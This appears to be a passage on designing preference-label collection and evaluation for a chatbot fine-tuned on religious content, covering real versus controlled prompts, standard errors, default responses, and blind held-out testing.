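Replacing a fifth of the controlled prompts with real ones makes the estimate of the average effect in real use more precise, while only slightly reducing precision on value-conflict prompts. It also lets the builder check whether people choose differently when the prompts are real. But a random sample of 2,000 real prompts would include only about 100 value conflicts, too few for a good check. Selecting the real prompts so that 1,000 of them involve a value conflict would reduce the standard error of the effect on those prompts from 0.095 to 0.030. The selected prompts would still count as natural,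 as long as the builder recorded how they were selected.

Default responses matter most when the specially written replies sound least like a normal chatbot, because annotators may then prefer the default to both.

The most direct check on the finished model is to test it on untouched real conversations set aside before training. The original and trained models answer them at normal length, and people like the original users compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. The test needs some conversations in which religion matters, to see whether the answers have improved, and a larger number in which it doesn't, to see whether religion now appears where nobody wants it. If none of 300 unrelated conversations contains unwanted religious content, the true rate is probably below 1%.

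This test comes after the builder has paid for the labels, so a small version is worth running first. A few hundred choices on real prompts, with religious and secular replies of ordinary length and a default response, would show whether the preference measured on the controlled prompts persists. If it disappears, the builder can change the replies or the prompts before collecting the rest of the labels.
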